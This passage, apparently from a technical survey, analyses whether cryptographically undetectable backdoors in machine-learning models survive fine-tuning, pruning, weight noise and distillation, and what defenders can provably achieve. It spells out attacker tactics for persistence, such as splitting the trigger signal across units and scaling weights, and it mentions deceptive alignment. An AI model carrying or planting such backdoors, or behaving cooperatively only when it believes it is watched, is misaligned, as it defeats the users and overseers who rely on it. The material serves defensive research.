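The proof uses threshold units, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere even without the extra copies. Each unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat on either side, so a small change in a weight matters only if the weighted sum is exactly at the threshold. This happens in hand-built circuits, such as an AND gate with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, when both inputs are 1. The majority vote helps in that case, but setting the threshold to 1.5 would solve the same problem with one copy.

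Threshold units give no useful gradient, so people usually replace them with a smooth function during training. This also restores the gradient in $N'$. A natural smooth version of the vote is the probability that at least two of three independent votes are yes, which is $3v^2 - 2v^3$ if each is yes with probability $v$. Its slope, $6v(1 - v)$, is zero when $v$ is exactly 0 or 1 but 0.54 when $v = 0.9$, so fine-tuning would change copies whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1.

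Users would also notice a network that training cannot change, whatever the loss function. If the bank fine-tuned $N'$ for a new type of loan, the loss would stay constant, however long the training ran and whatever data the bank used. A single gradient calculation would reveal this, and anyone who looked at the weights would find three identical networks. The attacker therefore gains persistence but loses white-box undetectability, at least where honest training returns models that can still learn. The plain signature backdoor suits an attacker better, since only the verification circuit stays fixed while the classifier learns normally.

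If an obfuscated circuit is converted into a network of threshold units, gradient descent can't train the honest version either, so a client would have no reason to be suspicious when fine-tuning doesn't change the network.

The theorem also applies only when the loss depends on the weights solely through the network's answers. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies the weights by $1 - 10^{-6}$. If the thresholds don't shrink along with the weights, an AND gate with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 stops working when both weights fall below 0.75, after about 290,000 steps. The majority vote doesn't prevent this, because all three copies decay together. But 290,000 steps is a lot of fine-tuning, and the attacker can make the gate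 last longer by lowering its threshold to 1.1.

### Further training of the random-weight backdoors

The theorem does not cover backdoors in random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave their persistence open. Their proof does give part of the answer for the Gaussian pancakes. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of each hidden unit's feature, so the weighted sum also changes sign for any output weights that leave a sufficient margin. A client who keeps the hidden layer and refits the output layer, even from scratch on trusted data, therefore keeps the backdoor.

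Training the hidden weights as well could break it. The gradient of the loss with respect to $g_i$ is a multiple of the training input, so after some training $g_i$ has become $g_i + \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$, where $x_j$ are training inputs and $a_{ij}$ are numbers. The inner product with the key has then shifted by

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,\langle x_j, \mathsf{bk}\rangle.$$

A shift of $\tfrac14$ turns the cosine by a quarter turn, and the activated feature then has no fixed relation to the original one. For a key of length 20, moving $g_i$ by 0.0125 in the key's direction is enough to cause this shift. However, training moves the weights in that direction only if the training inputs have a component along the key. If the key uses only coordinates that are zero in all the client's data, such as border pixels that are always black, the shift is zero and the backdoor survives any amount of such training.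 The attacker can choose these coordinates because the undetectability proof doesn't rely on their positions being secret.

Collins and colleagues implemented the pancake backdoor but did not test its persistence. They consider such a test a natural extension that needs more experiments but no new theory.

The planted vector of Bogdanov and colleagues survives any training of the later layers that keeps them well-conditioned, but their theorem doesn't cover training of the first layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the raised-variance backdoor to trained image classifiers and suggests that the persistence guarantees of 2022 carry over at least approximately. The backdoor survived five epochs of fine-tuning, among other treatments, but this doesn't establish that its gradient is zero. The paper also points out that fine-tuning always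 removes the backdoor if it continues long enough to amount to retraining. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, fine-tuning weakened a related backdoor much more in some configurations than in others.

### Deleting units that never respond

Pruning was one of the earliest defences against backdoors. The method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that a backdoor uses them. It cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, but only from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign classifier.

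Pruning should fully disable the plain signature backdoor. The 2022 paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the formula for $\tilde h$. The unit that computes $s$ outputs 0 on every clean input, so a client who runs the model on clean examples and deletes every unit that always outputs 0 will delete this one. That fixes $s$ at 0 and leaves $\tilde h = h$. Most of the verification circuit remains, because its individual checks pass on some inputs and fail on others, but it no longer affects the output.

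This treatment is also fairly safe for honest models. Suppose the client tests $N$ random examples on a network with $K$ units. The pruned model gives the same answers as the original on all $N$, since the deleted units contributed nothing there. There are at most $2^K$ ways to choose which units to delete. Any pruned model that disagrees with the original on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs would agree on all $N$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Adding up these probabilities shows that, with 99% confidence, the share of ordinary inputs on which the answer changes is at most

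$$\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln 100}{N}.$$

For 10,000 units and a million examples, this is about 0.7%. The examples don't need labels, and the client only has to run the model, not train it.

An attacker who expects pruning can spread the signal over several units. *Fine-Pruning* describes a pruning-aware attack against its own defence, and an attacker could adapt a signature backdoor too, for example by taking some bit $a$ that varies from input to input and storing the accept signal $s$ as the pair $a$ and $a \oplus s$. Both vary on clean data, so the client would not delete either. Known methods can run a whole circuit on split values like these without ever computing $s$ on its own. The client could merge units that always agree on clean data, which would catch this pair, but the attacker could then split the signal three ways.

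The pruning argument needs a unit, or a recognisable group of units, that carries the accept signal, and an obfuscated circuit need not contain one. The number of inactive gates can't reveal the backdoor either, because the obfuscated circuit is white-box undetectable. The client therefore has no reason to expect pruning to remove the backdoor, though this doesn't prove that the backdoor survives. The bound on lost accuracy is also of little use here, because keeping it below 1% for a language model's circuit, with its hundreds of billions of gates, would take more than $10^{13}$ examples.

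Pruning inactive units doesn't affect the Gaussian pancakes backdoor, because all the hidden units respond to ordinary inputs. Deleting some units at random wouldn't help either, because each remaining unit still reverses the sign of its feature when the attacker adds the key to the input.

### Training a student on the model's answers

In distillation, the client chooses inputs, records the suspect model's answers and trains a new model, the student, on both. The client may choose each input based on earlier answers, but takes nothing else from the suspect model. For the signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. It follows, though they don't state it, that an efficient client without the key will almost certainly record the same answers as it would from $h$, so the backdoor doesn't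 pass to the student.

As in the proof of black-box undetectability, the backdoored model $\tilde h$ and the original model $h$ give the same outputs until the client submits an input with a valid signature, which an efficient client does only with negligible probability. If the client never submits such an input, distilling $\tilde h$ and distilling $h$ with the same random numbers produce students with identical weights.

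Except with negligible probability, the student is therefore the same one that $h$ would have produced. Snoogle can still write signatures into applications, but they affect the student only as other random-looking bits in those positions would. For the simpler checksum backdoor with 128 groups, the chance that the backdoor affects a student trained on a billion queries is at most about $3 \times 10^{-30}$.

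The guarantee also applies to the obfuscated classifier of Kalavasis and colleagues. If the honest and backdoored circuits gave different answers to any distillation query with noticeable probability, someone with the honest circuit could use this to distinguish the real backdoor from a version whose check no input can pass, where the answers never differ. The undetectability proof rules out such a test. Obfuscation can therefore hide the mechanism from a client who prunes the circuit, but it doesn't protect the backdoor from a client who distills using only the circuit's answers.

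The client also has to choose the distillation queries without help from the attacker. If the bank distils its classifier on last year's real applications, Snoogle's customers may have altered some of them to activate the backdoor, and the student will then learn from the backdoor's answers. It can't learn to verify signatures from a few examples, but it might memorise those applications or learn some other pattern in them.

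The student can also inherit any flaw already in $h$. If Snoogle trained $h$ to favour applicants from a certain street, the student may learn the same preference. The argument shows only that adding the signature check gave the attacker no further advantage.

For random-weight backdoors, the argument fails at its first step, because there is no clean original that agrees with the suspect model everywhere except on inputs that nobody can find. With Gaussian pancakes, adding the key flips the answer for almost every input, so the flip is a property of the function as a whole. A student that matched the model closely on both $x$ and $x + \mathsf{bk}$ would reproduce it. If the client queries only ordinary inputs, $x + \mathsf{bk}$ lies far outside the student's training data. Nothing in particular would then make the student copy the flip, but no proof rules it out. White-box undetectability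 doesn't settle whether the student copies it, since it concerns tests by people without the key.

The planted vector can pass to a student in the same way. Suppose the student's outputs are within a distance $e$ of the original's on both $x$ and $x + \mathbf z$, and the original maps these two inputs to within $\delta$ of each other. By the triangle inequality, the student maps them to within $2e + \delta$ of each other. The attacker therefore keeps more of the advantage when the student matches the original more closely.

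Distillation generally isn't much less work than retraining, because someone still has to train the student. A client who hired Snoogle for its computers or expertise would have to find those elsewhere. Distillation does make labels easier to get, because the suspect model can label a loan application immediately, while the bank would otherwise have to wait years to find out which borrowers repaid their loans.

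### Adding noise to the weights

Gaussian pancakes depend on a fine pattern in the hidden weights, which noise can blur. We can calculate how much noise this takes. Suppose the client adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to every hidden weight. The inner product of a unit's new weights $g_i'$ with the key is then

$$\langle g_i', \mathsf{bk}\rangle = k_i + \tfrac12 + e_i + \tau\,\|\mathsf{bk}\|\,z_i,$$

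where $k_i$ is a whole number, $e_i$ is the tiny original error and $z_i$ is a standard normal number. One way to measure the hidden pattern is to average $\cos(2\pi\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle)$ over all the units. In the backdoored network this is close to $-1$, because all the inner products are near half-integers, while in an honest network it is close to 0. For a standard normal $z$, the average of $\cos(cz)$ is $e^{-c^2/2}$. Setting $c = 2\pi\tau\|\mathsf{bk}\|$ shows that after adding the noise, the expected value is about

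$$-\exp\big(-2\pi^2\tau^2\|\mathsf{bk}\|^2\big).$$

The same formula, with $\|x\|$ in place of $\|\mathsf{bk}\|$, tells us how much of an ordinary input's feature survives on average. The table compares a key of length 20, which has 100 non-zero entries, with an input of length 1:

| Noise $\tau$ | Share of the key's pattern left | Share of an ordinary feature left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.998 |
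| 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.98 |
| 0.06 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | $5 \times 10^{-35}$ | 0.82 |

The key is much more sensitive than the input because it is much longer. The attacker can't use a short key because the hardness result behind the backdoor requires a length of at least $2\sqrt r$ for $r$ non-zero entries. Using more non-zero entries makes the lattice problem harder, but it also makes the key longer and the pattern easier to blur. The client doesn't need to know the key, only roughly how short it could be.

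Once the pattern is gone, adding the key has the same effect as adding any other vector of that length, so the answer is more or less random. The key-holder can no longer flip answers reliably, but the model still isn't robust to such large changes.

Noise also affects the ordinary answers. With $\tau = 0.06$, an input of length 1 and output weights of total length 1, the weighted sum of the features shrinks to 93% of its old value and picks up a random error of about 0.26. The effect is larger for longer inputs. The theory guarantees only a margin of one over some polynomial in the number of units, which can be much smaller than 0.26, so the client generally has to refit the output layer. A very wide network may have margins far larger than this error, and the client can check its accuracy on held-out examples.

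This removes most of the benefit, because fitting the output layer is essentially all the training that Random Fourier Features require. With the same work, the client could discard the hidden weights, draw new ones and fit the output layer to those. The new weights are independent of the key, so this is certain to remove the pancakes.

The other backdoors respond quite differently to noise. In the ReLU construction, noise adds $\tau^2$ to the weights' variance in every direction, so the relative excess in the secret direction falls only from $\theta$ to $\theta/(1 + \tau^2)$. Halving it requires $\tau = 1$, which means adding noise as large as the original weights.

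For the planted vector, noise raises each entry of $\mathbf{Az}$ from nearly zero to about $\tau\sqrt n$. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, an outsider can find a vector that gives entries of about $0.1\sqrt n$. Noise with $\tau = 0.1$ would therefore remove most of the key-holder's advantage, while changing the first layer's outputs by about 10%.

The signature check can withstand noise of any fixed size. Multiplying a threshold unit's weights and threshold by 1,000 doesn't change what it computes, but makes noise of 0.06 too small to matter. Unusually large weights might attract an inspector's attention, but anyone who inspects the network can already see this backdoor.

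### Editing weights and rebuilding from answers

Fine-tuning, pruning and noise all start from the weights that the attacker supplied. A model with 100 million weights of 32 bits each contains 3.2 billion bits, and the attacker may have influenced all of them. Whether an edit disables the backdoor depends on where the attacker put it, and an attacker who knows the usual edits can choose a mechanism that survives them. For example, pruning removes a plain signature check but not a backdoor hidden in weights drawn from the Gaussian pancakes distribution. Adding noise disables the pancakes backdoor but not the signature check.

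A client who distills the model into a new one, the student, takes only the model's answers from the attacker. A million yes-or-no answers carry at most a million bits of information, and with the signature backdoor, every one of them is almost certainly the answer the original classifier would have given. The result no longer depends on how the attacker arranged the weights, but on which inputs the client chooses, how many of the answers are wrong, and whether the client has the resources to train the student.

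## When removing a backdoor is as hard as training again

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, a client without the key has no efficient way to test whether fine-tuning, pruning or distilling the model removed it. They can look instead for a method proven to work on any accurate model, but it is only useful if it takes less work than training a new model, and for some tasks no such method exists.

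### Why the client can't check the result

If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, the backdoored model remains indistinguishable from an honestly trained one after both undergo the same efficient treatment, whatever it is. Otherwise, anyone could detect the original backdoor by treating the model first and then testing it.

Suppose the bank has a test that passes 99% of honest models after treatment. It will also pass 99% of treated backdoored models, give or take a negligible amount. This is true whether the treatment removes the backdoors or leaves them working, so the bank can't use the pass rate to tell whether the treatment worked.

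An undetectable backdoor may not survive an attempt to remove it, because survival depends on both the treated model and the key, while undetectability concerns the model alone. If a client discards the suspect model and trains a new one, the new model has no backdoor, and its distribution is the same whether the original was honest or backdoored. Adding noise to the weights is less drastic, and enough of it destroys the Gaussian pancakes, although nobody without the key can tell noisy pancake weights from noisy normal ones.

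The argument also helps defenders. Anything they can measure efficiently without the key, such as the accuracy a model loses in treatment, comes out the same for honest and backdoored models. Researchers can therefore measure this loss on models they trained themselves and expect the same loss on backdoored ones.

If a backdoor is only black-box undetectable, the argument covers fewer treatments, because the treatment and the test that follows it may access the original model only through queries. Distillation meets this condition, so even someone who reads all the student's weights can't tell whether the original had a signature backdoor. Pruning doesn't, because it uses the original's weights. A treatment that uses the weights could, for example, search them for a verification circuit and, if it found one, replace the model with one that refuses every loan. A few queries to the treated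 model would then reveal the backdoor. With the plain signature backdoor, a client can look at the pruned network and see that the verification circuit no longer affects the output.

### When queries are no better than examples

A defender with a suspect model can draw labelled examples from a trusted source and query the model. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues use the term "mitigator" for a procedure that tries to produce a clean model, or clean answers, from these examples and queries. Training from scratch uses only the examples, so any saving from mitigation has to come from the queries. The paper describes two situations in which the queries give no saving.

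The first result makes no assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. It relies on a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 about agnostic learning, where the goal is to find a classifier whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in some class, however the labels arise. The theorem uses the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling the set, some classifier in the class gives exactly those labels. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is above $t$" can label any single applicant either way, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers on $n$ features, it is $n + 1$.

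Suppose that an algorithm $A$ learns a class of VC dimension $d$ using both examples and queries to the labelling function. Feldman showed that a learner without queries can do the same in almost the same time, using on the order of

$$\frac{d \log(d/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The learner simulates $A$:

1. It draws this many labelled examples and stores them in a table.
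2. Whenever $A$ asks for a random example, the learner picks a random row of the table.
3. Whenever $A$ queries an input in the table, the learner returns the stored label. For other inputs it can return any label, as long as it is consistent.
4. It outputs the classifier that $A$ produces.

$A$ has to work for every distribution of inputs, including the one that picks a random row of this table. Inputs outside the table have probability zero under that distribution, so their labels don't matter. $A$ therefore finds a classifier that does nearly as well on the table as any in the class. The table is large enough that every classifier in the class has nearly the same error rate on it as on the whole population, so the result is also good for the population. (This step requires $A$ to choose its output from the class. A classifier that merely memorised the table could do badly everywhere else.)

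If Snoogle is honest and its model labels every input correctly, a mitigator still has to return an accurate model. The mitigator is then a learner with query access to the correct labels. By Feldman's theorem, it can't in general be faster than a learner that has never seen Snoogle's model.

The simulation fails if $A$ only has to work for one known distribution, because a table of examples does not resemble, for example, the uniform distribution over all inputs. Querying the model can then help a great deal. Suppose the correct label is the parity of a secret subset of the input bits. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples if some of the labels are wrong. But a defender with a model that is right on 90% of inputs can take a random input, flip one bit and check whether the model's answer changes. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random,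 so the model answers both correctly at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over a few dozen repetitions shows whether the bit is in the subset. The mitigators that Goldwasser and colleagues construct all assume a known distribution of inputs.

### Labels with no structure

Knowing the input distribution isn't enough to remove a backdoor if the labels have no pattern. In the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, and a separate coin toss decides the correct label of each. Knowing some labels doesn't help predict the others. A mitigator that draws $k$ examples and makes $q$ queries can do no better than to record the labels it has seen in a table of at most $k + q$ entries and guess the rest.

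A learner without queries can fill a table of the same size by drawing more examples. Some will be repeats, but $t$ draws produce an expected

$$2^n\left(1 - \left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^t\right) \ge \frac{t}{2}$$

different inputs, as long as $t$ is at most $2^n$. So $2(k + q)$ examples are enough on average, provided that $k$ and $q$ are each at most a quarter of $2^n$. With 20-bit inputs, for instance, a mitigator with 10,000 examples and 200,000 queries can fill in about 20% of the labels and guess half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. A learner needs about 234,000 examples to match this.

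This bound uses only the requirement that the result be accurate, and it even lets the mitigator query a perfect model. Secure mitigation also requires the result to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the trainer supplies. Goldwasser and colleagues don't say so, but under this requirement the queries become worthless. Take two tasks that differ only in the correct label of a single input $x$. The same model can be accurate for both, so when the mitigator is given that model, only the trusted examples can show which task it faces. The chance that $k$ examples include $x$ is at most $k/2^n$. Security extends this limit to every other accurate model, including a perfect one. Averaged over all tasks and inputs, the accuracy is therefore at most

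$$\frac12 + \frac{k}{2^{n+1}}$$

plus a negligible amount. In the 20-bit example this is 50.5%, which a learner can reach by memorising the same 10,000 examples and ignoring the model.

Real tasks are rarely this unstructured, since nobody could learn them if they were. The results still show that a secure mitigator must exploit some structure in the task, and Alam and Saalmann list which structure is necessary as an open question. The bounds also count a query the same as a labelled example, although the bank gets the model's answers much sooner than true labels. A mitigator that saves nothing by this count could therefore still save the bank a lot of time, if it can use the model's answers safely.

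### A game with a random input

Both bounds concern defenders who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a defender who can read the weights might do better. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies such a defender, but gives it a different task, which is to decide whether a model's backdoor fires on one given input. Undetectability doesn't rule out success at this task, because an inspector looking for a backdoor normally has no input that activates it.

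The task is defined as a game between an attacker and a defender, played over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that map $n$ bits to 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$, so that $f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
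4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender gets a complete description of the function, and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$ and see that function's own answers on them.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for the original function, and rejecting is correct for the backdoored one.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues call $x^*$ the trigger, but it is a complete input rather than an alteration to one.

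The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$, which prevents it from removing a peculiarity from $f$ and calling the result backdoored. Suppose instead that the attacker chose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, and that each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would see a function with one random special input, along with an unrelated random input. No strategy could do better than guessing, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

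### Unlimited computation

Christiano and colleagues show that when defenders have unlimited time, their best chance of winning depends largely on the VC dimension $d$. For a backdoor that changes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers, that chance is between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, and never below one half, since the defender can always guess. With $d = 1000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand, the attacker can hold the defender to about 50%. Defence is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

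The attack behind the upper limit uses a set of $d$ inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives $d - 1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the rest of the probability on the last one. The original function labels the $d - 1$ inputs at random. If $x^*$ is one of these $d - 1$ inputs, the attacker flips only its label, which is possible because the class shatters the set. A random labelling with one flipped label is still a random labelling, so the defender can only guess. The probability that $x^*$ is one of the $d - 1$ inputs is $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and the defender then loses half the time.

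The defence behind the lower limit resembles distillation. The defender uses the suspect function's outputs on random inputs to predict its output on the input being checked, and rejects that input if the prediction differs from the actual output. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the label of a new random input from $m - 1$ examples with an error rate of at most $d/m$. If $m$ is about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, the chance that the examples include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree is at most a fifth. If they include no such input, the prediction is the same as if the defender had sampled the original function. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh examples and takes a majority vote, so occasional wrong predictions don't change the result. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and 2,000 votes are more than enough.

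Here $x^*$ must be chosen at random. The prediction method is accurate for random inputs, but it may fail on a few, and an attacker who could choose $x^*$ would choose one of those.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't learn from examples. The defender picks a random function $g$ near the suspect function $f'$, with probability proportional to

$$p(g)\, e^{-m|g - f'|},$$

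where $p$ is a fixed starting distribution over the class and $|g - f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree. If $g$ and $f'$ give different answers on the input in question, the defender rejects. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of picking any particular $g$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, or about 7.4 if $m = 1/\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore has little influence over which function the defender picks. With a suitable $p$, this defence is almost as reliable as the voting method, apart from a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues hope that it might be cheaper in practice, because it needs only one random function and could start from the weights the defender already has.

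### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method takes exponential time, so we can infer little from it about what a real defender can do. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy wins with confidence $1 - \delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

Every class that is efficiently learnable is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable in the standard PAC (probably approximately correct) sense if an efficient algorithm, given random examples labelled by any function in the class, almost always finds a close approximation to that function. The defender runs the voting strategy with this algorithm in place of the slow prediction method. But the defender must train a new model on the suspect model's answers for each vote, and needs more than $200 \ln(1/\delta)$ votes, which is over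 900 for 99% confidence. The defender therefore needs less labelled data than someone who starts again with trusted data, but does far more training.

Some classes of functions are easy to defend but can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove this for a class of $2^n$ functions with random outputs. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close to $f$. The defender can therefore always accept. No algorithm can learn the functions efficiently, because their outputs have no pattern. The example is artificial, and the proof gives every party access to a huge shared table of random bits.

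Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most $s$ leaves. The defender follows the given input through the tree, counts the number $D$ of distinct bits checked, and rejects the input if $2^{-D} \le \delta/s$. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and $\delta = 0.01$, the defender rejects if the tree checks 17 or more distinct bits.

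The inputs that reach the same leaf as $x^*$ in both the original tree and the backdoored one make up a share of at least $2^{-(D + D^*)}$ of all inputs, where $D$ and $D^*$ are the numbers of bits tested on the two paths. The trees disagree on $x^*$, and each gives the same answer to every input at a leaf, so they disagree on all of these inputs. The share is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon < (\delta/s)^2$, at least one of the two paths must be long enough for the defender to reject. This path is almost always in the backdoored tree, because $x^*$ is random and the original tree's leaves at the end of such long paths together receive at most a share $s \cdot \delta/s = \delta$ of all inputs.

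This check uses no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Learning a tree generally takes at least as many examples or queries as there are input bits, so defending a tree this way takes less work than training it again. But for a 1,000-leaf tree, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change fewer than one answer in ten billion.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it looks at how the model computes its answer. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it sees signs that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. Training a replacement may not fix that problem, since a similar training process would have caused it.

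Mechanistic defences can also fail. One possible defence checks whether any gate in a logical formula receives a combination of inputs that is rare on ordinary data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$" on a single input, but on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. An attacker who splits an accept signal to survive pruning exploits the same weakness, because the rare event never appears at any one place in the circuit.

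### Circuits that can hide anything

Christiano and colleagues also prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including running a neural network.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. In a puncturable version, the owner of a key $K$ can make a reduced key that works on every input except $x^*$ and gives no useful information about the output there. The proof compares three circuits, all padded to the same size and then obfuscated:

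| Circuit | Output on $x^*$ | Output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $f$ | Computed with the full key | Computed with the full key |
| Intermediate | Correct bit, stored in the circuit | Computed with the reduced key |
| Backdoored, $f^*$ | Opposite bit, stored in the circuit | Computed with the reduced key |

The original and intermediate circuits give the same output on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored bit. To tell them apart, the defender would have to know which bit is correct for $x^*$, and the reduced key doesn't reveal this. So no efficient defender can tell the original circuit from the backdoored one, even given the complete circuit and the input. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller doesn't help the defender, because the backdoored circuit is wrong on only one of $2^n$ inputs.

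The attacker in this proof also chooses the task and picks one that looks random to everyone else. The theorem therefore shows that no defence works for all circuits, but a defence might still work for models of a particular kind. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which are believed to be hard to learn, are efficiently defendable.

### Two different kinds of success

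The two approaches give the attacker almost opposite powers:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input | The attacker | Chance |
| Access to the suspect model | Queries only | Complete description |
| Trusted labelled examples | Available, though some methods don't use them | None |
| Correct labels | May be noisy | Exactly match a function in a known class |
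| What counts as success | An accurate result that is essentially the same for every accurate model supplied | Recognising whether the answer on the given input is wrong |

In the bank example, Snoogle decides which applications to alter, so letting the attacker choose the input is more realistic. The random input in the game is drawn from $\mathcal D$, and an application carrying a signature or a pancake key usually doesn't look like an ordinary draw from $\mathcal D$. The positive results for the game therefore don't directly cover those backdoors.

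Christiano and colleagues require more in another way. Their defender must tell whether an answer is wrong. With only two possible labels, this also reveals the original function's answer. A secure mitigator doesn't have to recover that answer for every application, as long as it is accurate on average and Snoogle can't influence where its mistakes fall.

When labels have no structure, the impossibility result for mitigators that can only query the model needs no cryptographic assumptions. Extending this kind of result to defenders who can read the whole model requires obfuscation, because the weights might otherwise reveal the attack.

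### Mitigation where detection is impossible

Both settings raise the question of whether it is easier to answer a malicious input well or to recognise it as malicious. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study this for an honest trainer whose model faces adversarial inputs. The trainer publishes a model $f$, and the attacker studies it and submits an input. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the input if $f$ gets it wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may answer in place of $f$, and must either answer correctly or flag the input. Neither defender may flag more than a few ordinary inputs.

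If each input has only one correct answer, as in classification, the two defences are equivalent. A defender who can detect bad inputs can return $f$'s answer on any input they don't flag. A defender who can mitigate can compare the mitigated answer with $f$'s and flag the input if they differ, since they can't both be right.

The second half of this argument fails for generative models, where a prompt can have many valid answers. Two good models will usually answer differently, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where a backdoor can be mitigated but not detected. If training takes $K$ samples, the mitigator needs only about $\sqrt K$ new ones, or on the order of 1,000 for a model trained on a million. No detector works, even if it uses polynomially many samples in $K$ and the attacker uses only a constant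 number.

In this task, each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level $k$ is itself a question at level $k + \sqrt k$ or above. Answering questions at level $k$ takes about $k$ samples. If the model can answer questions up to level $K$, an attacker can feed its answers back to it as new questions and reach one it can't answer after about $\sqrt K$ rounds. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted, which hides their level, so the attacker encrypts the hard question too. A detector then can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question or check whether the model's answer is valid. The mitigator has extra samples, so it can answer slightly harder questions than the model can. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to produce a valid answer without reading the question or knowing its level. Digital signatures prevent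 the attacker from inventing much harder questions.

The task is artificial, and the proof requires advanced forms of encryption and zero-knowledge proof. Gluch and Goldwasser also point out that their equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer is malicious. Comparing answers can still help the bank if it has a secure mitigator. If the suspect model and the mitigator are each 99% accurate, they disagree on at most 2% of ordinary applications. They also disagree whenever Snoogle's backdoor produces a wrong decision and the mitigator is right, and the bank can then pass the application to a human reviewer.

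## Averaging predictions over nearby inputs

A client who can't tell whether a treatment has removed a backdoor can leave the weights alone and change how they use the model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) propose averaging the model's predictions over many points around each input. If a small trigger flips the prediction at one point but not at the points around it, the average will hardly change.

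Let $h$ be the supplied model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, and let $t$ be a noise vector whose $d$ entries are independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb E_t\,[h(x + t)].$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, but the client can estimate it by running the model on $k$ noisy copies of $x$. The estimate is within 0.01 of the true value with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-k/20{,}000}$, so about 106,000 copies give 99% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.1 at the same confidence takes only about 1,060 copies. The number of copies doesn't depend on $d$, but the client has to run the model on all of them for every answer.

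### Why the output can't jump

The theorem has two halves. The first holds for every model with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, however maliciously the trainer designed it. For all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - y\|.$$

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and those of $y$ form a cloud of the same shape centred on $y$. If $x$ and $y$ are much closer together than $\sigma$, the clouds almost coincide, and the model receives nearly the same mix of inputs in both cases. With $\varphi$ as the density of the noise,

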